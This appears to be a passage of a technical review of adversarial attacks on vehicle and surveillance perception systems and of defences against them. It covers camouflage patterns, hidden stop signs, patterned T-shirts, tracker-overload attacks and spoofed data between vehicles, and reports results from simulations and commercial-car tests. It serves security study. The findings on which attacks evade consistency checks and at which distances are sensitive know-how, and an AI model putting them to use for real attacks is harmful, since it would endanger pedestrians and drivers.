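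Lyu and colleagues designed their pattern, BEVCA, to change how the car appears on the detector's overhead map. In simulation, they recorded each scene with and without the car and trained the pattern to make the two maps similar around the car's position. A pattern trained on the whole map had almost no effect, since the car affected only about 3% of it.

The experiment used 150 recorded samples each of the car in normal paint, with BEVCA, and with CNCA, an earlier pattern for single-view detectors. The table shows how much each pattern reduced detections, as a share of those in normal paint.

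| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The researchers designed the pattern using only BEVFormer-base, yet it transferred well to the other three detectors. This is worrying for carmakers that rely on keeping their models secret. However, all four detectors are research models that build an overhead map, and the study used one car.

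Even here, the six cameras pointed outwards in different directions, so the car was usually in one or two views. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most for a surveillance network, which is a person in patterned clothing seen by several widely spaced cameras at once.

A pattern that covers the whole car is visible from every side. In simulation, BEVFormer-base's average precision was 0.62 for the normal car, 0.60 with a small patch designed for 3D detectors and 0.19 with BEVCA. The comparison favours BEVCA, because Lyu and colleagues used the published patch without adapting it to their car.

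The camouflage still had weak spots. Lyu and colleagues measured average precision at 24 combinations of direction and distance, with 40 simulated scenes for each. Averaged over distance, it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 from every direction, but at single positions it ranged from almost zero to 0.64. The highest value, at 15 metres in one direction, is about the average for a car in normal paint, so the pattern seems to have done nothing there. From the same direction, average precision was 0.12 at 10 metres and 0.40 at 25 metres. A vehicle driving past a camouflaged car would go through several positions, and a system that keeps its best detection could benefit from those where the camouflage is weak.

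Lyu and colleagues also retrained the detectors on 500 simulated samples that contained the camouflage. BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely, from 0.19 to 0.62, while BEVFormer-small rose from 0.29 to 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the normal car. They tested the retrained detectors only on the pattern used in retraining, so a newly designed pattern might still evade them.

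## Tests of defences that look for inconsistency

Consistency checks examine the system's output, so they don't have to be trained on a particular pattern. Something the system labels a person should move like a person, keep a plausible shape and appear in every other camera that has a clear view of the spot. The check raises an alarm when any of these expectations fails.

When someone is hiding, the cameras can disagree only if at least one has detected them. An alarm triggered by disagreement between cameras therefore never catches anyone who would be missed by a rule that accepts a detection from any one camera. In the earlier example of four independent cameras that each miss an evader 70% of the time, at least one camera detects the evader in 76% of encounters, and the cameras disagree in 75%. Against the uneven attack, the figures are 40% and 27%. The alarm helps more if the system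 requires several cameras to agree, because it flags detections that the system would otherwise discard. It can also reveal a wrong label, a shifted box or a false object.

Detections from different cameras also differ when there is no attack, for example when a van blocks one view. The check therefore needs an estimate of what should be visible to each camera, and errors in that estimate cause false alarms.

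### Checking a label against movement

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, introduced PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with the history of its box. It works in four steps:

1. The detector and tracker supply a class c and a sequence of boxes.
2. For each new box b, given by its centre, height and width, a recurrent neural network updates a running summary g of the track: g_i = R(b_i, g_(i−1)).
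3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class and picks the most probable one, c′.
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from c.

A car ahead usually has a wide box that stays near the middle of the image. A pedestrian on the pavement has a narrow box that drifts towards the edge as the camera approaches. PercepGuard doesn't use the image itself, so a pattern that makes the detector label a car as a person has no direct effect on the check.

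Five frames were enough for the check to reach a decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but their driving videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames per second, the check might need more than five frames.

According to the paper's abstract, PercepGuard detects 99% of attacks by people who know about the check and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but these figures come from different tests. Each patch in the table is 60 pixels square, in an image 416 pixels square, and is large enough to cover the back of most cars in the footage.

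| Test | Attacker plans for the check | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving video, patch | no | 100% | 5% |
| Driving video, patch | yes | 85.7% | 5% |
| Driving video, over half the image altered | yes | 42.4% | 5% |
| Simulation with speed data, patch | yes | 99.4% | 8% |
| Simulation with speed data, larger area altered | yes | 96.9% | 8% |
| Simulation, patch, attacker also falsifies the speed data | yes | 72.7% | 8% |

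An attacker who plans for the check can change the shape of the box as well as the label. Suppose one car follows another at 30 miles per hour, and a patch gives the car in front a tall, narrow box labelled "person". The box hardly moves in the image, as a real pedestrian's might if the following car were standing still. With speed data, the network can detect that this "person" is keeping pace with a moving car. However, the two tests used different datasets, so part of the rise from 85.7% to 99.4% may come from the switch to simulation.

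In road tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck or aimed a projector at the truck from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, missing two in which the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed. These tests used smaller patches, 20 pixels square. In driving video, PercepGuard caught 98.7% of attacks of that size even when the attacker planned for it. Man and colleagues estimate that the larger patch, which is harder to catch, would take a 120-inch outdoor display costing perhaps $40,000, so the road tests didn't cover it.

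PercepGuard can't detect a hiding attack, because an undetected object has no track to check.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means in an hour

The number of false alarms depends on how many objects are tracked as well as on the false-alarm rate per object. The BDD100K driving videos that Man and colleagues used contain about 130,000 tracked objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or roughly 7,300 tracks per hour. The table is based on one decision per track and also includes a quiet road with 600 tracks per hour. The last row is for a network trained in simulation and tested on real video.

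| False-alarm rate | Measured on | Alarms per hour, 7,300 tracks | Alarms per hour, 600 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | driving video | 365 | 30 |
| 8% | simulation | 584 | 48 |
| 17% | driving video, after training in simulation | 1,241 | 102 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a car in ordinary traffic would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. To get only one every ten hours, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0014%. The rate in real traffic may also differ from 5%, because Man and colleagues measured it on objects selected to reduce the imbalance between classes.

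Most alarms would be false even if attacks were fairly common. If one track in 10,000 were under attack and the check caught 99% of them, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Waiting for several alarms on the same track would help only partly, because an unusual track that isn't under attack will probably keep triggering false alarms.

The harm an alarm can do depends on how the car responds. If the car ignored every object that failed the check, it would sometimes ignore a real pedestrian who moved oddly. Man and colleagues recommend passing the alarm to the planning software as a warning instead.

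### Checking an object against its parts

VOGUES, from Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, looks for the parts that an object should have. A pedestrian should have a head, a torso and limbs, and a car should have wheels and bumpers. The check runs alongside the normal detector and tracker:

1. A separate network crops each object out of the image.
2. A pose-estimation network finds the visible parts of each object and joins them into a set.
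3. The software removes duplicate sets and draws a box around each remaining one.
4. For each class, it tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set of parts. A pair is allowed only if the two boxes' IoU reaches a threshold, typically at least 0.5 for a car.
5. If anything is left unpaired, VOGUES raises an alarm. Otherwise, a recurrent network checks whether the parts are moving plausibly over time.

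If an attacker hijacks a pedestrian's track, the box moves away from her body parts, leaving both unpaired. If an attacker hides her from the detector, her parts have no box. VOGUES can therefore catch some hiding attacks, provided the attacker's pattern doesn't also defeat the pose network. To reduce that risk, Muller and colleagues chose networks whose weaknesses differ from the detector's. They don't expect VOGUES to catch a realistic false object, such as a projected image of a person, because its parts are convincing too.

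With an overlap threshold of 0.5 IoU, two boxes of equal size still match when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A pedestrian's 50-pixel-wide box could move 16 pixels, and a car's box could move about 60 centimetres. A higher threshold would catch smaller shifts but would also reject more legitimate pairs, since neither network places its boxes perfectly.

Crowds are also likely to cause false alarms, because a single unpaired person triggers the check. If each of 20 people has a 1% chance of being unpaired by accident, independently of the others, VOGUES raises a false alarm 18% of the time.

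VOGUES caught 99.5% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones when the attackers didn't know about it. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8% for driving and 3.0% for surveillance. The driving rate would mean more than 1,900 flagged frames per hour at 30 frames per second if it applies to single frames, or about one alarm per hour if it applies to one-minute clips.

An attacker who plans for VOGUES has to move the box and the parts together, and make the parts move naturally. Muller and colleagues found that this takes much stronger alterations, but their figures differ widely. They report alterations 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers, and 49.9% stronger than in an attack that ignores the check. The figures may rest on different comparisons. A 49.9% increase would be a modest obstacle for an attacker with a brighter projector. Muller and colleagues accept that an attacker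 with no limit on the alterations can always succeed.

### Why a consistent falsehood passes

A consistency check compares two outputs and raises an alarm if they differ by more than some tolerance. It can't compare either output with the truth, so an attack passes if it changes both in the same way or keeps the difference within the tolerance. Consistent with this, PercepGuard's detection rate in simulation fell from 99.4% to 72.7% when the attacker controlled the speed data as well as the image.

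Xie and colleagues note that existing consistency checks can catch earlier attacks on trackers, so they adapted FlyTrap, the umbrella pattern that draws a tracking drone closer, so that its false boxes stay plausible in position and over time. A consistency check flagged the adapted version only 2.8% of the time. For comparison, PercepGuard wrongly flags 5% of ordinary objects, and VOGUES has an overall false-alarm rate of 3.3%. If the check used on FlyTrap had a similar false-alarm rate, it gave practically no warning of the attack.

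The box shrinks smoothly, so its movement and shape are consistent with a person walking away. To detect the error, the drone would need a measurement that the umbrella doesn't affect, such as a distance reading from a second sensor.

Very small errors can also pass consistency checks. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car, which slightly changed the box that a passing vehicle's lidar detector drew around the car. The vehicle's prediction software turned these changes into a false path for the parked car, which could make the vehicle brake or change lane. They report a collision rate of up to 63% on nuScenes, apparently counting cases where the false path crossed the vehicle's planned path. A consistency check flagged the attack in 4 of 400 scenes,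 because the attack did not need to move the boxes off the car and so produced little inconsistency.

If a hiding pattern makes every camera miss a pedestrian in every frame, the outputs are consistent, and a defence that looks for inconsistency has nothing to detect.

### Checks between vehicles

Vehicles that share sensor data can check one another's reports and learn about things they can't see themselves, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. But a report is most valuable when it covers a place the receiving car can't observe, and the car can't check such a report against its own sensors. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind TraSw) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The vehicles in the study exchange overhead maps of learned features,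 computed from lidar data instead of camera images.

In the Pretend Benign attack, a compromised vehicle sends features that agree with the receiving car's own observations wherever those are strong. Where they are weak or missing, it removes real objects and adds false ones. On OPV2V, a simulated benchmark, the attack lowered average precision from 0.91 to 0.53. Two earlier defences, which compare vehicles within a single frame, accepted the false features every time. A fast version prepared without access to the receiving car's model lowered average precision to 0.61, and the stricter of the two defences still accepted it 97.6% of the time.

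Lin and colleagues designed STTrust, published in November 2026, to catch these attacks by adding evidence over time and a trust score for each sender. It first rejects features that clearly conflict with the car's own. It then shifts the sender's previous map to allow for movement and compares it with the new one. An overlap of at least 0.45 counts as good, 0.30 or less as a strong anomaly, and anything in between as a mild anomaly.

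A new sender needs five good messages in a row before STTrust accepts its data. After that, one strong anomaly or two mild ones within the last 11 checks suspend it, and it needs at least four good messages in a row to return. Permanent exclusion takes at least nine strong anomalies in 11 checks. Lin and colleagues tested the stages separately on OPV2V:

| Checks in use | Pretend Benign rejected | Fast version rejected | Honest messages accepted |
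|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Current frame and movement over time | 80.3% | 38.5% | 94–96% |
| Current frame, movement and trust | 99.9% | 95.1% | 70% |

Assigning trust by sender identity makes the defence work, but it also discards 30% of honest messages. The discarded messages may come in runs, because a suspended sender must regain trust before its messages are accepted again. At ten messages per second, a pedestrian whom only that sender can detect would disappear for at least 0.4 seconds.

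Average precision barely reflects this cost. With STTrust, the receiving car scored 0.88 under attack on OPV2V, compared with 0.89 if it excluded the compromised vehicle perfectly. On V2V4Real, which contains real recordings from two vehicles, STTrust matched perfect exclusion. But a rule that ignored every message would have done equally well there, because the car had only one partner and scored 0.55 alone, compared with 0.53 with an honest partner.

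None of the three versions of Pretend Benign in these tests was built to keep its false objects moving smoothly from frame to frame. An attack that did so would be a harder test of STTrust, for the same reason that FlyTrap's adapted version was harder to flag.

### Keeping the tracker on time

False detections can also make a tracker too slow to use. SlowTrack, a 2024 attack, alters a video so that the detector reports many objects that don't exist. The tracker starts tracks for them and keeps each one for up to R frames after its last match. With at most D detections per frame, the number of tracks can grow to about R × D, and the work of matching them to detections can grow to about R × D². Keeping unmatched tracks longer helps against brief hiding attacks but makes this attack worse.

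Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, described a defence in October 2026 that limits this work inside the tracker. It monitors six counts and ratios, including the number of tracks and the share that find a match. Real objects usually keep matching from frame to frame, while false ones match less often. TrackShield then limits the work in three ways:

- When the counts look abnormal, it allows at most 15 new tracks per frame.
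- If they look abnormal in three of the last five frames, it deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: young, rarely matched or low in confidence.
- At all times, it caps the number of tracks and detections that enter each matching stage, using limits set from normal footage.

On one MOT17 video, the caps allowed at most 564 comparisons between tracks and detections per frame, whatever the attacker did. Gu and colleagues ran ByteTrack on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots:

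| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 milliseconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, new-track limit and deletion | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

Without an attack, TrackShield added about a millisecond per frame and lowered MOTA from 57.6 to 56.5. At the most sensitive setting for what counts as abnormal, it intervened on nearly every normal frame, and MOTA fell to 17.4.

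The full system kept fewer than two tracks under attack, in a scene that normally has about 20. In a separate accuracy test, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real boxes and reported 189,508 false ones. TrackShield cut the false boxes to 36 but missed 12,047 real ones, or 99.8%. The defence keeps the tracker running on time, but the output shows an almost empty street, as it would after a successful hiding attack.

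The caps also don't limit work done before matching. BoT-SORT, for example, computes appearance features for every detection. TrackShield cut its tracking time from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds per frame, and nearly all the remaining time went to computing those features for false detections.

Gu and colleagues argue that poor output still gives backup systems a chance to respond if it arrives on time. Those systems would need a warning, because a nearly empty street looks normal by itself, and TrackShield's monitor could provide one. At a less sensitive setting, it triggered on 91.8% of attacked frames and 0.5% of normal ones. An attacker who kept the monitored counts close to normal might avoid the warning, though not the caps. Gu and colleagues didn't test this case.

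## From simulated driving to commercial cars

A tracking error doesn't always change what a car does. The car may find the object again in time to stop, or it may lose the object at the distance where it has to start braking. Recorded video can't distinguish these cases, but closed-loop tests can, because the software controls a simulated or real car and the car's new position determines what the camera sees next.

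### A high average and no missed stops

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) ran closed-loop tests of patterns that hide stop signs. The tests covered five combinations of three published attack methods (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. RP2 is the 2018 sticker attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*.

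The researchers first printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands across this range. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in a virtual San Francisco. In every frame, the simulator either kept or dropped a detection of the sign, using the rate measured for that distance. The car's software combined a Kalman-filter tracker with a route planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

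Averaged over the nine bands, the five attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. None of them made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The software always had a track of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is

d = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53.1% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph, that was early enough.

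We can learn very little about the attack from the 71.2% rate for RP2 against YOLOv2. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv2 detected each sign.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Sign with RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 metres | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 metres | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 metres | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 metres | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 metres | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 metres | 0% | 0% |

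Beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 couldn't detect ordinary stop signs or stickered ones, but the attack's average success rate counts those misses as successes. An ordinary stop sign scores 66% by the same measure. The stickers made a difference only within 10 metres, which is too close for a car travelling at 25 mph to stop in time.

The study's main results list no violations for YOLOv2 at any of the three speeds, but the detector's short range also limits what this shows. A later comparison includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, so it leaves out 30 and 35 mph for YOLOv2. The evidence that RP2 was harmless therefore comes mainly from the tests at 25 mph.

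*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a central reason for testing attacks on real hardware with the whole driving loop active.

### Attacks aimed at the braking decision

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work between the point where the detector can first find an ordinary sign and the point where the car has to start braking. The table compares the new version, SysAdv, with the published patterns. The success rates are shares of frames, and the last three columns show how often the car crossed the stop line.

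| Attack and detector | Success, all distances | Success, critical distances | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, published | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3, published | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5, published | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
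| FTE on YOLOv5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The overall success rate is a poor predictor of violations. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 62.3% of frames and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph, while the published RP2 pattern had a higher overall success rate and caused none.

The attack was easier against a faster car, which has to brake before it gets its clearest views of the sign. At 35 mph the car has to react about 20 metres from the sign, and the redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car can react as late as about 10 metres from the sign. The pattern worked in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so it caused no violations until the researchers adjusted it further, and then in only one in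 ten runs.

It seems hard to make a pattern that works at every distance as a car approaches a sign. In a separate simulation, Wang and colleagues trained RP2 on a wide range of sign sizes. It hid the sign almost perfectly within 5 metres and beyond 25 metres, but in no more than about 6% of frames between 5 and 20 metres. Views from different distances are therefore still partly independent tests of a pattern, as long as the car gets them in time to use them.

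The researchers also varied the brakes and the tracker's thresholds, H and R, using FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph.

| Tracker settings | Published, hard braking | Redesigned, hard braking | Published, gentle braking | Redesigned, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4, R = 6 (Apollo) | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| H = 3, R = 5 (Autoware) | 0% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| H = 4, R = 40 (Zhu and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | about 40% | about 100% |

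The approximate values are based on the study's averages of 18% for the published pattern and 98% for the redesigned one. Hard braking is 6 metres per second squared and gentle braking is 3.4.

Keeping lost tracks for 40 frames instead of five or six gave no visible protection. A high R only preserves an existing track. Beyond 25 metres, the redesigned pattern hid the sign in at least 99.7% of frames, so the tracker almost never got the four consecutive detections it needed to start a track.

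Gentle braking mattered more to the published pattern. It lengthens the stopping distance at 35 mph to about 36 metres, and YOLOv5 detected an ordinary sign in only 25% of frames at 35 to 40 metres. Some of the violations with gentle braking may therefore come from the detector's limited range rather than the attack.

### Pedestrians in patterned T-shirts

The published stop-sign patterns failed because they were weak at the critical distances. An older T-shirt pattern for hiding pedestrians had less of this problem. Between 20 and 25 metres, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 96% of frames, from YOLOv3 in 76% and from YOLOv5 in 37%. At the same distance, the published FTE pattern hid a stop sign from YOLOv5 in only 12% of frames.

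Wang and colleagues tested the T-shirt pattern in the same simulation and counted how often the car hit the pedestrian. Each cell gives the collision rate for the published pattern, then for the redesigned one.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0%, 50% | 50%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 0%, 70% | 10%, 80% | 60%, 90% |

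On average, the published pattern caused a collision in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. The claim that attacks designed on single images don't affect driving therefore holds for the stop-sign patterns in this study but not for the T-shirt.

The collision rates probably overstate the danger on a real road. The researchers added the T-shirt pattern to recorded video digitally, whereas they had printed and filmed the stop signs. The simulated car relied on its camera alone, without the radar or lidar that many automated cars carry. The results also include no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothing, so it isn't clear how many of the collisions would have happened without the pattern. Still, every run included the tracker, which prevented only a fifth of the collisions with the published pattern at 35 mph.

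### What random misses leave out

Within each distance band, the simulator dropped detections independently from frame to frame, whereas misses in real video tend to occur in consecutive frames.

Treating misses in different frames as independent probably made the published patterns look too harmless. SIB hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If those misses are scattered at random, the tracker still usually gets enough detections in a row. But if they all came from about one approach in ten, in which glare on the printed pattern hid the sign throughout, a car travelling at 30 mph would run the stop sign in about a tenth of its approaches. A test of ten runs would then have a 36% chance of showing no violation.

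For the redesigned patterns, the error probably goes the other way. At 35 mph, YOLOv5 found the sign with the redesigned FTE pattern in 6.6% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. If frames were independent, the chance of it finding the sign in all of any given four consecutive frames would be about 1 in 50,000. If the detections instead all came from one approach in 15, the car might stop in time in about 7% of approaches.

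The detection rates came from one printed copy of each sign, filmed on sunny days, so the simulation also leaves out how weather and light vary between encounters. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on real cars remained unclear and named tests of commercial systems as an important next step.

### Four commercial cars

Some of the same researchers ran those tests in the study that introduced the SysHA and SysAA formulas. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. They label the cars C1 to C4 and say only that they are among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

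The researchers tested RP2, SIB and FTE again, this time as black-box attacks. Since they couldn't examine the cars' software, they designed each pattern on two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. They put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The temporary signs couldn't be on any map, so the cars had to recognise them by camera.

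The researchers also tested whether the cars stored signs in memory. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Attack combinations that worked | Remembered a sign hidden for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| C2 | stop, speed limit | 2 of 12 | yes |
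| C3 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| C4 | speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

All four cars recognised the ordinary signs every time. Of the 30 combinations of attack, research detector, car and sign, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. The two successes were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, both against C2's recognition of stop signs.

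An attack's success rate against research models did not predict whether it would work against the commercial cars. FTE had the highest reported success rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars, although its developers had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial car. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but the version designed using Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs.

The 6.67% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from two successes in 30 combinations. If those combinations are a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

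### Whether memory explains the failures

C2, C3 and C4 kept a sign in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only after passing the sign's position. An ordinary tracker with R = 60 would have dropped it after two seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization and suggest it is a major reason the attacks failed, because a hiding attack then has to work for the car's whole approach to the sign.

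To estimate the effect, they re-scored the three attacks with SysHA, which multiplies an attack's success rates over the stages of an approach. They scored each pattern against the research detector it was designed on and against six others.

| Attack | Frames hidden, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frames hidden, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
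| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE loses most of its apparent success because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB has no distance range that weak, so it keeps about half of its original rate.

These scores are averages over a range of memorisation times, and SysHA changes greatly with memorisation time. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70% if memorisation takes a full second and about 0.1% if it takes a single frame. The score of 45.1% therefore doesn't predict how SIB would do against any particular car.

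For the six other detectors, the average SysHA on stop signs is 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% measured on the cars for stop signs and speed-limit signs together. Wang and colleagues think this similarity suggests that memory matters. However, the attacks on the cars worked in two of 12 stop-sign combinations and none of 18 speed-limit combinations, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of signs.

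Memory alone can't explain the results for individual cars. C2 was the only car that any attack fooled, yet it kept stop signs in memory for the full 60 seconds. C1 didn't keep them in memory, and all six attacks on it still failed.

That doesn't rule out a benefit from memory. C1 lost signs within 20 seconds, the shortest gap tested, but it may have kept them for a few seconds, as an ordinary tracker does. The scoring also helped C1, because a stop-sign attack failed if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it. C1 could therefore defeat an attack with one good view, even without a long memory. A fairer test would run the same car with memory on and off, which outsiders can't do with commercial software.

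Poor transfer between models is probably a larger part of the explanation. A pattern designed on one detector may have little effect on a detector trained differently, and extra frames don't change that. Six of the 90 attack runs succeeded, and they made up two complete sets of three, as one would expect if the match between pattern and model decides the outcome. If the successes had fallen at random, the chance of this grouping would have been about 1 in 1.4 million.

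The re-scored attacks show a similar effect. RP2 hid the sign in fewer frames on unfamiliar detectors than on the one it was designed against, but its SysHA was higher on the unfamiliar ones (14.5% versus 6.6%). This can happen if the pattern hides the sign from one of the six detectors throughout the approach, since that detector alone would add almost 17 points to the average.

Wang and colleagues don't know why C2 was so vulnerable. They suggest that carmakers may tune recognition to avoid false alarms, or that commercial cars run older models because new ones take a long time to reach production.

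The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If an attack works on 90% of frames and a car needs one second to memorise a sign, SysHA falls from 79% at 30 mph to 24% at 5 mph. But speed matters much less if the outcome depends mainly on whether the pattern suits the model. Driving slowly also produces less motion blur, which could help either the detector or the pattern. The researchers chose 5 mph because it was the car park's speed limit, and nobody has repeated the comparison at road speeds.

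### Fake signs and cars that remember them

A car that stores every sign it detects also stores false detections. SysAA, the corresponding formula for attacks that create a fake sign, gives SIB's fake stop sign a success rate of 87.6% on the detector it was designed to fool and 64.2% on other detectors. When SIB is used to hide a sign, its success rates are 45.1% and 12.4%.

A later test on commercial cars is consistent with this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of drives. Between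 drives, the researchers moved each car away from the site until the sign had cleared from its memory, so that one early success couldn't inflate the rate.

Memory should make fake signs work more often than hidden ones, which fits the rates of 97% and 6.67%. But the tests used different patterns, signs and cars, so they don't show how much of the gap memory caused. In separate tests, the new pictures fooled unfamiliar research detectors far more often than SIB's did, which would help on a commercial car with or without memory.

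A single detection may be enough to put a false speed limit on the dashboard, because the car displays the limit as it passes the sign. Making a car stop is harder. In a simulated test, Ma and colleagues found that their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier patterns never did. They attribute the difference to the detector recognising their sign from as far away as 30 metres, but the earlier SIB pattern only from about 15, which left the car too little time to react.

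Carmakers could require detections at several distances before a car memorises a sign. Like any rule that requires more detections to agree, this would make it harder to get a fake sign accepted but easier to hide a real one, because the attacker would have to prevent fewer detections.

### Official tests of recognition in video

The stop-sign experiments involve one car and usually one camera. For surveillance networks, the most relevant official tests are those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measure how well software recognises faces in video, but not whether it can detect a person whose face isn't visible.

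*Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) tested 36 algorithms from 16 suppliers on people who were mostly unaware of the cameras. In one experiment, people walked freely through a mock aircraft boarding bridge while three cameras filmed them at the same time. The table shows how often each supplier's software failed to identify them, for each camera and for all three combined. The last column is the product of the three separate miss rates, which is the combined miss rate expected if the cameras were independent.

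| Supplier | Ceiling | Right | Left | Combined | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 26% | 35% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| Eyedea | 46% | 64% | 50% | 38% | 15% |
| 3M Cogent | 53% | 62% | 53% | 41% | 17% |
| Toshiba | 63% | 70% | 60% | 58% | 26% |

Three cameras helped only as much as 1.2 to 1.5 independent looks would have. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which allowed ten false matches per camera but only ten in total for the combined result, so the combined system had to be stricter about what counted as a match. The rest probably comes from causes that affect all three cameras at once, such as a person hiding their face by looking down at a phone.

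Getting a better view from one camera reduced misses more than adding two cameras did. When NIST added a screen with sound and video to make people look up, NEC's miss rate on a single camera fell from 26% to 10%. But an evader who knew about the screen could ignore it.

Seeing people at different times and places helped far more. In a sports arena with 11 cameras, NEC's software missed 31% of people in single appearances but only 1% when Grother and colleagues combined all appearances over several hours. At one well-placed camera, combining appearances over time cut the miss rate from 14% to 2%. These people had many more than three chances to show their faces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing them at spaced-out times. Grother and colleagues warn that such a result may come too late to be useful, since a shop gains little from learning at closing time that a thief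 came in that morning.

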